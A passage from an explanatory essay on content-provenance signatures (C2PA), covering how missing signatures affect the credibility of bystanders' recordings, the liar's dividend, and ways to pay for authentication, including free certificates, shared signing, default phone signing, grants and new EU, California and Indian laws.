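An observer could avoid the pooling error by asking what phone made the recording, but a forger can claim to own an old phone too. If such claims tripled the number of unsigned fakes attributed to the old-phone group, from 90 to 270, only 76% of that group's unsigned recordings would be genuine. Observers would need a way to confirm the phone's model, which might require the bystander to reveal more information.

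The calculation shows how step 3 could be true, but not that real observers make this mistake. The label experiments didn't test whether they do. Researchers could test this by showing people the same unsigned video, telling only some of them that the phone was too old to sign it, and comparing the two groups' judgements.

### Who is already believed less?

Some people are taken less seriously than others when they accuse the police. In 2017 the US Justice Department reported that Chicago investigators had upheld complaints from white people at a higher rate than complaints from Black people. Part of the difference could reflect the evidence people had, such as a video or another witness, so it doesn't by itself measure prejudice, but it supports the claim that some groups start at a disadvantage.

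It is harder to show that the people whom others already doubt are the same people who can't sign. Most iPhones don't sign photographs by default, and their owners include many lawyers and surgeons, while a student with a second-hand Pixel can produce a trusted signature. In rich countries, at least, the two groups overlap only partly.

However, a surgeon can more easily do without a signature. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that a long-established news organisation declined to take part in C2PA because it regarded its brand as its credibility. When it publishes an unsigned picture, readers can rely on its name, but when a bystander posts one, they have little to go on besides the file. Even if viewers discounted all unsigned content equally, people with no other source of credibility would suffer most. Step 4 therefore doesn't require the groups to overlap perfectly.

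Even if all four premises are true, step 5 doesn't quite follow. The premises show that people who can't sign would lose credibility, but some people whom others already doubt will be able to sign and may gain a great deal. We also have to compare this outcome with a world without provenance. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that as synthetic media spreads, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether, in which case the bystander's picture would lose credibility even without provenance.

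### What recordings do for people whom others doubt

The philosopher Regina Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), argues that recordings help us rely on each other's word in two ways. They can correct false testimony after an event. They also encourage people to tell the truth, because a recording might expose a lie.

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Don Fallis explains how fakes make recordings less informative. A video of an officer hitting a man carries information because such a video is much more likely to exist if the officer hit him than if he didn't. As fakes get easier to make, that difference shrinks, so even a genuine video tells viewers less. The person who filmed it can't fix this by being honest. A reliable signature could restore some of the lost information, because a signed video would be harder to fake.

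Together, these ideas make a strong case for provenance. If recordings lost their value as evidence, a police chief would still have official reports, a press office and officers willing to testify, while a bystander whom the public is inclined to doubt may have only the recording. A phone's signature also works the same way regardless of its owner's accent or skin colour, so it could help someone convince a prejudiced listener.

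In a 2022 article, WITNESS gave the example of a human rights defender who films a war crime with a C2PA camera, then blurs people's faces in software that records the edit. Viewers can see what has changed and what hasn't. A record like this might have helped the people behind the Georgian protest video, which a detector flagged after someone had made ordinary edits.

Rini's second point also raises a concern for critics of provenance. If courts and newspapers take only signed recordings seriously, a police officer has less reason to fear cameras in a neighbourhood where most people have cheap phones. The officer might then be less careful to tell the truth, even if nobody ever disputes a particular video.

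### Who collects the liar's dividend?

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the phrase "liar's dividend" for what a dishonest person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They expect such lies to become more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes, according to a Brennan Center essay on deepfakes and elections. Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* (2026) says that dismissing something true has become "nearly free", while checking it remains slow.

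Even powerful people can have trouble proving that a picture is genuine. In July 2026, after a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online, his office released a real photograph. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that none of the forensic tools could definitively show that it was genuine. But a senator has staff and can call a press conference, while the bystander has no similar way to show reporters that the police hit the man.

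The experimental evidence for the liar's dividend is mixed. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) told people about real political scandals and gave some of them a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When the evidence was text, these politicians kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. Williamson, summarising the experiments in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, notes that the lie worked less well against video. In another experiment by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, a fact-check eliminated the benefit, which suggests that proof can help if it reaches the people who heard the lie.

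*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that falsely calling real evidence fake could also work against video. In the study, 182 people in Germany watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Some participants then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and others read an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more likely to think the video was fake.

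But this comparison probably exaggerates the dividend, because an apology admits fault and may itself lower a politician's ratings. The researchers also estimated that people believing the video was fake explained only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points. A signature that proved the video genuine might therefore remove only a small part of the politician's advantage.

A similar lie failed in Sudan, where the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording was AI-generated. Of the popular comments that Mohamed analysed, about 91% expressed distrust of Ardol's statement and only about 2% expressed belief in it. Many commenters thought that no AI system at the time could have produced the recording's inside jokes and overlapping voices. Others said they already knew what Ardol was like. Current generators might be able to produce such a recording, but people who judged Ardol by what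 they already knew of him would still have reason to distrust his claim.

All of these studies concern politicians, and none tests what happens when a police department dismisses a bystander's video. The claim that the liar's dividend hurts the powerless most therefore depends on the argument that they have less corroborating evidence, which is plausible but which these experiments didn't measure.

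### A bystander's video of a police shooting

In April 2015 Michael Slager, a police officer in North Charleston, South Carolina, shot and killed Walter Scott, an unarmed Black man who was running away. Slager said Scott had taken his Taser and he had feared for his life. Feidin Santana, a passer-by, had filmed the shooting on a phone. Santana was afraid and considered deleting the video, but gave it to Scott's family. The authorities charged Slager with murder on the day the video became public, and he later pleaded guilty to a federal civil rights offence.

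The video corrected false testimony, as Rini says recordings can, and it needed no signature. In 2015 nobody could have plausibly claimed that AI had generated it. Suppose someone films a similar shooting today, no other footage exists, and the police department says the video is AI-generated.

The table uses the assumed figures from the example above. It also assumes that the department would call every fake video fake, along with a quarter of genuine ones. In the two rows with pooling, viewers can't tell which kind of phone made the video.

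| Situation | Chance it is genuine, before the denial | After the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody signs anything | 90% | 69% |
| Signed video, viewers pool the groups | 98% | 94% |
| Unsigned video, viewers know the phone couldn't sign | 90% | 70% |
| Unsigned video, viewers pool the groups | 73% | 41% |

After the denial, viewers think there is a 94% chance that the bystander's video is genuine if it is signed, compared with 69% if nobody signs anything. This supports the argument that proof is especially valuable to someone facing a powerful liar.

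But a bystander with an old phone is much worse off if viewers pool everyone. After the denial, viewers think a genuine video is more likely to be fake. The department's lie is the same in every row, but it does more damage when the missing signature has already made viewers doubtful. Provenance therefore makes the liar's dividend smaller for people who can sign and larger for people who can't.

These results also depend on how reliable signatures are. If forgers could get half their fakes signed instead of a tenth, the signed video would fall to 77% after the denial, and the unsigned video in the last row would rise to 55%. A weak signature helps its owner less and hurts others less, provided viewers know it is weak. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that C2PA may mislead people who rely on it too early, so viewers might give signatures more weight than they deserve.

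Real disputes usually involve more evidence than this example does. A second bystander's video, a bullet's path or an officer's contradictory statements could matter more than a signature or its absence. Fear also matters, since Santana nearly deleted the video, and someone in the same position today might do so if they thought a signature would help the police find them.

### When each side is right

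Supporters of provenance are right about a disadvantaged group if enough of its members can sign their recordings. Without a signing system, viewers in the example would give every recording a 90% chance of being genuine. With one, viewers who don't distinguish between the groups give the old-phone group's genuine recordings an average chance of only 75%, because so few are signed. The average returns to 90% only when the group signs about 72% of its genuine recordings.

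The group reaches that point sooner where fakes are more common. If half of all recordings are fake, instead of a tenth, the group has to sign only about 43% of its genuine recordings to be as credible as it would be without a signing system. So provenance is more likely to help disadvantaged people in, say, a war with many fake videos than in a town where almost every video is real. In either case, they must also be able to sign without exposing themselves, and their audience has to care about evidence.

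The critics are right when signing is rare in the disadvantaged group but common elsewhere, and viewers don't ask why a signature is missing. If viewers ask and can verify that the phone was too old to sign, the missing signature does little harm. If they can't verify it, forgers will give the same excuse, and viewers will doubt honest people with old phones.

Both sides can also be right. In the example where half of all recordings are fake and the old-phone group signs 43% of its genuine ones, viewers give that group's genuine recordings an average 50% chance of being real, the same as without a signing system. They give genuine recordings from people with new phones an average of 75%. The old-phone group has lost nothing, yet it is 25 points behind. The gap may not matter much to someone sharing a holiday video, but it matters to the bystander if the police department's body cameras sign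 their footage, because the public has to decide which side to believe.

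## Ways to pay for authentication as a public good

Provenance can help people whom others already doubt, but only if enough of them can sign what they record. Many can't afford to, so someone else would have to pay. Only some parts of the authentication system are public goods, and those parts are already free. This weakens the usual argument for using taxes or donations, which is that authentication is a public good.

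### Which parts are public goods

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a supplier can keep people out. A street light is a public good because it shines on everyone who passes and nobody uses it up. A sandwich is a private good. A streaming service is a club good because an extra viewer takes nothing from the others but the company can lock out anyone who doesn't pay.

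| Part of the system | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can a supplier keep people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA specification | No | No | Public |
| Open-source code | No, though its maintainers have limited time | No | Public |
| Trust list, for people checking files | No | No | Public |
| Trusted status, for makers of signing products | Only through the queue for review | Yes | Club |
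| Certificates | Yes, each serves one holder | Yes | Private |
| Phones and cameras | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Detection software | Hardly, unless forgers practise on it | Yes, if it runs on the supplier's servers | Club |
| A forensic expert's time | Yes | Yes | Private |

The bystander can get everything in the first three rows for free and still be unable to produce a trusted signature. DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, describes conformance as more like product certification than taking part in an open-source project.

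Public goods still cost money to make. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, volunteers from interested companies spent more than a year designing the conformance program, in a task force with co-chairs from Arm and Google. Some club goods could become public at almost no cost. For example, IPTC could put its members-only guidance online, though it would then have one less benefit to attract paying members.

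Public confidence in signatures is more like what economists call a common resource, such as a shared fishing ground. Every signer benefits from it, but a careless signer can damage it for the rest, which is a good reason to review products before trusting them.

### Why people sign too little

When the bystander signs a picture, most of the benefit goes to other people. Viewers can check it, an editor may avoid an afternoon of phone calls, and the man in the picture has better evidence for his lawsuit. The bystander has to do the signing and may be visited by the police. Economists call the benefit to others a positive externality, and people tend to do too little of anything that produces one.

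Suppose signing costs the bystander $5 in time and worry, brings the bystander $3 in credibility, and is worth one cent to each of 1,000 viewers. The total benefit is $13, but the bystander won't sign because doing so would mean a personal loss of $2. A payment of slightly more than $2 would change that, and so would a phone that made signing effortless.

Early adopters have even less reason to sign their content, because few viewers know how to check a signature. Platforms have little reason to display credentials while few files carry them.

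But signing can also harm others. If viewers don't ask why a signature is missing, each new signature makes honest unsigned recordings slightly less believable. If this harm comes to $9 in the example, the total benefit falls to $4, less than the $5 cost, and paying the bystander to sign would do more harm than good.

A subsidy should therefore go to people who probably couldn't sign without it. Paying a national broadcaster to sign pictures it would have signed anyway achieves nothing, and paying people with new phones to sign more could leave people with old phones worse off.

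### How Let's Encrypt made web certificates free

Website owners once faced a similar problem. A site needs a certificate before browsers will make an encrypted connection to it. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Administrators often spent over an hour installing a certificate and had to repeat the work every year or so. More than half of page loads were still unencrypted.

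Two groups were separately planning a free certificate authority: staff at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and a team from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights charity. They joined forces in 2013 and founded the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) to run Let's Encrypt. Mozilla, the EFF and two technology companies, Akamai and Cisco, committed money in late 2014, before the service had issued any certificates.

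A new certificate authority needs browsers to trust it, which takes more than money. Browser makers keep their own trust lists, and an addition can take years to reach older devices. ISRG looked into buying an existing authority's place on those lists, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, but instead persuaded IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for its certificates. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) says that Let's Encrypt could not have launched its trusted certificates without IdenTrust.

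Automation kept Let's Encrypt cheap to run. Software on a website requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random value. The software posts that value on the site, and Let's Encrypt checks that it is there and issues the certificate without human review. Aas and colleagues report that ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, not counting donated services. Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates a day that September, and at that rate each one cost less than a cent.

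Over the four years after the launch, the encrypted share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser roughly doubled, to between 72% and 95%. In its anniversary post, ISRG says the worldwide share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years, but its annual report, ISRG (2025), gives a starting share of 39%. The increase was large on either figure, but ISRG doesn't claim all the credit. Chrome, for example, began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure" in July 2018.

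Free certificates did not make the paid ones cheaper. In 2019 the five large sellers charged at least as much as they had in 2015. A non-profit that offered free certificates for Content Credentials might likewise not lower prices for publishers it couldn't accept.

ISRG has become less dependent on companies. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding in 2018. In the first ten months of 2025, when it was also running other projects, sponsorships made up 40% of its income, grants 24% and contributions 23%. ISRG still worries that people will take a service for granted if they never have to think about it, and stop paying for it.

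### Where the comparison fails

C2PA (2025) says that any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the requirements can join its trust list. A non-profit could therefore issue free certificates for Content Credentials, but it would have to check much more than Let's Encrypt does.

Let's Encrypt issues certificates to anyone who can show they control a website, but a C2PA signing certificate requires a product that has passed the conformance program. SSL.com's free certificates therefore don't help anyone whose product is still waiting to pass.

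For an identity certificate, IPTC requires the certificate authority to confirm that the publisher is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction and that the applicant is acting on its behalf. Let's Encrypt has never offered such checks, partly because software can't fully automate them. A free certificate wouldn't help an outlet that its government refuses to register.

The strongest signatures also depend on keys held in a security chip inside the device. Unlike a website, which can get a new certificate in minutes, a phone without that chip can't add it through a software update.

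The identity checks may be less of an obstacle than they seem, because there are far fewer newsrooms than websites. Let's Encrypt served 762 million sites in 2025 and had to automate everything. If a non-profit spent four hours a year checking each of 10,000 newsrooms, at $60 an hour, the checks would cost $2.4 million a year. If its servers, audits and engineers cost another $3 million, about what ISRG spent in 2018, the total would be $5.4 million, or $540 per newsroom.

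This is slightly more than the cheapest commercial certificates, if those cost $500. A new authority would save money only for publishers that would otherwise buy more expensive ones, so a charity might do better to negotiate a bulk discount with an existing seller. Newsrooms in countries under sanctions might not benefit from either. ISRG, for example, can't serve everyone because it has to follow American sanctions law.

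### Signing through a shared platform

Let's Encrypt also grew because other companies handled certificates for their customers. ISRG gives Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites and online shops, much of the credit for the first day it issued a million certificates. A shop owner on one of these services could get encryption without knowing anything about certificates.

A company that supplies publishing software to local newspapers could put its system through the conformance program for Content Credentials once and then sign every customer's pictures. Each newspaper would still need its own identity certificate. The supplier would pay up front and probably recover the money through subscription fees.

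Early versions of this idea exist. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* reports that C2PA's plans for 2026 included support for a "minimal generator product", a signing tool that publishers could use as a model instead of each designing their own. C2PA points to the US Department of Defense, which displays Content Credentials on DVIDS, the site that distributes pictures from military units around the world, so photographers in those units don't have to build their own pages to display them.

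News agencies and public broadcasters could also sign more pictures for people outside their own staff. If an agency checked 2,000 pictures from bystanders a year, spending an hour on each at $40 an hour, it would pay $80,000 a year and the bystanders would pay nothing.

The agency would put its own name on those pictures, so it would probably reject many that were genuine but hard to confirm. A public broadcaster might also hesitate to sign a picture that embarrassed the government that funds it.

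With shared signing, one failure can also affect everyone who relies on it. When Nikon withdrew its certificates, the owners of one camera model lost their credentials. If a publishing supplier's key leaked, thousands of newspapers could lose theirs on the same day.

### Pooling detectors and experts

Newsrooms can share a detection contract too. If 100 small outlets each check ten clips a month, together they check 12,000 a year. One of Reality Defender's annual contracts allows 36,000 scans for $10,800, or $108 per outlet. If the company's $399 plan is billed monthly, an outlet buying alone would pay $4,788 a year. The company would have to agree to the sharing, and it has a reason to refuse because it could earn more by selling each outlet its own plan.

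The experts would cost far more than the software. If one clip in 20 needed three hours of an examiner's time at $75 an hour, the pool would need 1,800 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. That would cost $135,000 and bring the total to $1,458 per outlet. All of these figures except the software prices are assumptions, but the software would still be a small part of the bill if its price doubled.

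Members or donors can pay for such a pool. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force relies on donated expertise, while TrueMedia closed its free detector partly because of upkeep costs. A pool that charges its members is less likely to close when a donor loses interest, but it excludes outlets that can't pay.

One examiner could handle 600 clips spread evenly over a year, but not 60 in the two days before an election, when every member of the pool would want an answer at once. The pool would need rules for which clips to examine first, and an unknown bystander's clip could easily have to wait behind one of a minister's disputed speech.

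Membership rules would help keep forgers away from the detector, but they would also keep out a bystander who doesn't know any of the members.

### Phones that sign by default

If ordinary phones signed every photo and video, bystanders wouldn't have to apply to anyone or remember to open a special app. Google's Pixel 10 already does this for photos. Everyone who buys such a phone helps pay for the feature, including people who never need to prove anything.

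The cost per person could be very small. If signing added $1 to the cost of a $150 phone, few buyers would notice, but on 100 million phones a year the total would be $100 million, more than charities are likely to provide. Only manufacturers can easily collect that much money in such small amounts.

Google has more reason to pay than most phone makers because it also owns YouTube, so it keeps some of the benefit that signed videos bring to viewers. IPTC notes that YouTube uses C2PA data to tell viewers that a video was "created with a camera". The externality problem remains for a company that makes cheap phones and owns no large platform, because it would be paying mainly to help viewers on other companies' platforms.

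Default signing would also take years to reach most people, and those who buy second-hand phones would wait longest. Suppose nobody in a group has a signing phone, a quarter of its members replace their phones each year, and every new phone signs everything. The group would sign 25% of its genuine recordings after one year, 44% after two and 68% after four. In the earlier example, people with old phones needed to sign about 72% of their genuine recordings to be as credible as they were without provenance. This group would reach that level in the fifth year, and until then its members could be worse off.

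### Grants and digital public goods

WITNESS warned in 2022 that certificates came "at a hefty cost" and called for funding for a range of C2PA tools to meet the needs of users around the world. Grants have since paid for some of these tools, including the cameras Suspilne received. Governments also fund the underlying infrastructure. ISRG announced that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had given €1 million to help Let's Encrypt prepare for quantum computers.

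The number of outlets a grant helps depends more on what it pays for than on its size. If a twelve-person outlet spends $21,500 in the first year, as assumed earlier, $1 million would get 46 outlets started. The same $1 million, given to publishing suppliers at $300,000 each, would add signing to three systems. If each system had 2,000 customers, the three could serve 6,000 outlets, though each outlet would still need an identity certificate.

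A donor may still prefer to fund the 46 outlets because it can name them in its annual report. Grants also tend to favour outlets with staff who can write applications in English. Some governments punish media that accept foreign money. Funding can also end suddenly. In 2025 the United States closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had been a major supporter of independent media abroad.

Open-source tools can seek recognition as digital public goods from the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a group backed by UN agencies, governments and charities. The Alliance keeps a registry of software, data and other resources that meet its standard, which requires an open licence, clear ownership, good documentation, privacy protection and a contribution to the UN's development goals. A free app for signing content could qualify, but a phone or an expert's time could not.

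The status doesn't come with money. It makes a tool easier for governments and donors to find, and gives them some assurance that they can adapt it without depending on one supplier. DHIS2, a health data system that the University of Oslo coordinates, is on the registry and still relies on donors. A signing app would also need to pass C2PA's conformance program before other people's tools would accept its signatures as trusted, and being on the registry doesn't meet that requirement.

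### What 10,000 newsrooms would cost

Donors may want to fund certificates first because they have a clear price and recipient. The table compares the cost of certificates for 10,000 small newsrooms with the cost of software and labour. It assumes, as before, that each newsroom has twelve people and needs six weeks of engineering in the first year and two in each later year, at $3,000 a week.

| Cost (all prices assumed) | Per newsroom | 10,000 newsrooms |
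|---|---|---|
| Identity certificates, each year | $500 to $2,000 | $5 million to $20 million |
| Certified software, each year | $3,000 | $30 million |
| Setup labour, first year | $18,000 | $180 million |
| Upkeep labour, each later year | $6,000 | $60 million |

A donor who bought every certificate would cover 2% to 9% of the first year's bill. Most of the newsrooms would probably leave the certificates unused because they would still lack the money for the rest.

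Even if engineers cost a fifth as much, setup would still cost $36 million, nearly twice the price of the most expensive certificates.

Shared publishing systems would reduce the cost much more. If the 10,000 newsrooms used 40 shared systems, and adding signatures to each system cost $300,000, setup would cost $12 million instead of $180 million. Much of the separate software bill would disappear too. Some newsrooms have their own systems, but even if a quarter of the 10,000 did and each paid the full $18,000, the total setup cost would be $57 million.

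A donor with $20 million could therefore buy one year of the most expensive certificates for all 10,000 newsrooms. Alternatively, the donor could add signing to all 40 shared systems for $12 million, buy every newsroom a year of the cheaper certificates for $5 million, and have $3 million left. The second plan is clearly better if the suppliers agree to it, but it doesn't help a bystander whom no newsroom will publish.

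### What the law requires, and who pays

Governments can also make companies pay. The European Union, California and India have passed rules, but most of these cover AI-generated content rather than genuine pictures.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text those systems generate. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment gave systems launched before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply, while those launched on or after 2 August had to comply immediately. Companies that break the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

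IPTC points out that the EU's voluntary code of practice recommends using C2PA data and watermarks together on AI-generated content. A large AI company can easily do both, but a volunteer who releases a small image generator may find even one difficult.

Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, distinguishes the duties of AI providers from those of organisations that use AI systems. These organisations must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. A newspaper doesn't have to label such text if an editor has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 doesn't require the newspaper to sign the bystander's genuine photo, or help it pay to do so.

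California's rules cover more of the system. The state passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024, then expanded and delayed it in 2025 through AB 853. Since 2 August 2026, AI providers with more than a million monthly users have had to put hidden provenance data in their images, video and audio. They must also offer a free tool that recognises their own system's output without revealing personal information it finds in a file.

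From January 2027 California will also require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and, where technically feasible, not to knowingly remove it. Cameras and phones that manufacturers first produce for sale in the state from 2028 must record the maker, model and time by default, where technically feasible, and let the user turn the feature off. Of these duties, only the last would put provenance data into the bystander's own pictures, but the act doesn't guarantee a signature that C2PA's tools would trust.

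India's internet rules, as amended in February 2026, require services that generate realistic synthetic media to label it and, where feasible, add permanent provenance data. Social platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label synthetic content.

The last column of the table is a judgement about who will end up paying for each duty.

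| Duty | Who is legally bound | When it starts | Who may end up paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: mark AI output | AI providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Subscribers and investors |
| EU: disclose deepfakes | Organisations using AI | 2 August 2026 | Those organisations and their customers |
| California: mark AI output, offer a free checking tool | AI providers with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | Subscribers and investors |
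| California: keep and show provenance data | Platforms with over two million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Advertisers and shareholders |
| California: record provenance at capture | Makers of phones, cameras and recorders | Devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 | Buyers, possibly worldwide |
| India: label synthetic media | AI services and large social platforms | 20 February 2026 | Platforms, and uploaders in time and trouble |

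A company can pass on more of the cost when its customers have fewer alternatives. Every phone maker in California will face the same rule, so none of them can gain customers by leaving the feature out, and buyers will probably pay most of the cost. An AI company that competes with free, downloadable models has less room to raise its prices.

California's device rule may do little for a bystander in Dar es Salaam, because Transsion, Africa's largest phone supplier, sells few if any phones in the United States. Google and Samsung, however, might build one version of each phone to sell worldwide. The platform rule could help sooner, because a signature made in Tanzania would survive on any site that chose to apply California's rule everywhere.

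None of these laws can force forgers to use tools that comply with them. Old fakes can also stay in circulation without labels, since the EU doesn't require labels on content published before the rules took effect.

### Not penalising unsigned content

Editors, courts and platforms can also give non-financial help to people who can't sign their content. They can stop treating a missing signature as evidence that content is fake unless they know that the device would normally have signed it.

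C2PA's deployment guidance gives two explanations for a file without credentials. Either the tool that made it was not conformant, or something removed the credentials afterwards. Both are common among genuine files, yet a few lines later the guidance recommends caution. C2PA could, at almost no cost, replace that recommendation with advice to ask whether the device could have signed the file.

Platforms would have to review how they rank posts as well as how they label them. A feed has limited room, so promoting signed pictures pushes unsigned ones down even if nobody labels them suspicious.

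Chrome's "Not secure" label pushed website owners to adopt encryption, so it is sometimes used as a model for the opposite policy, labelling content that lacks authentication. But Let's Encrypt had been giving away certificates for more than two and a half years when Chrome started labelling every unencrypted page, so site owners could usually remove the label for free. The bystander with an old phone would have to buy a new one, and the new phone still wouldn't sign the picture already taken at the march.

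This remedy also has drawbacks. If unsigned content never loses any credibility, some publishers won't start signing. Editors and platforms will also have to do most of the work of checking whether a phone really was too old to sign, though they have more resources for this than the bystander does.

The table compares removing the penalty with the six ways of paying. Removing the penalty is the only option that helps someone who, like the bystander, has already taken a picture and has no publisher, though it does not prove that the picture is genuine.

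| Approach | Money | Labour | Eligibility | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free certificates from a non-profit | Removes a small part | Little change | Product and identity checks remain | No change |
| Signing through a shared platform or publisher | Removes most | Removes most | Helps those the platform accepts | Protects sources if the publisher removes their data |
| Pooled detection and experts | Removes most, for members | Removes some | Helps members | Little change |
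| Default signing in ordinary phones | Removes most, if cheap phones include it | Removes nearly all | Helps owners of new phones | Depends on who can trace the certificates |
| Grants | Removes it while they last | Removes it if they cover staff | Can pay for a conformance application | Can increase it if new devices record more |
| Legal duties | Moves it to companies and their customers | Removes some | Could help buyers of new devices from 2028 | Depends on the law |
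| Not penalising unsigned content | Removes the pressure to buy | Moves checking to editors and platforms | Helps people who can't qualify | Lets people leave out identifying data |
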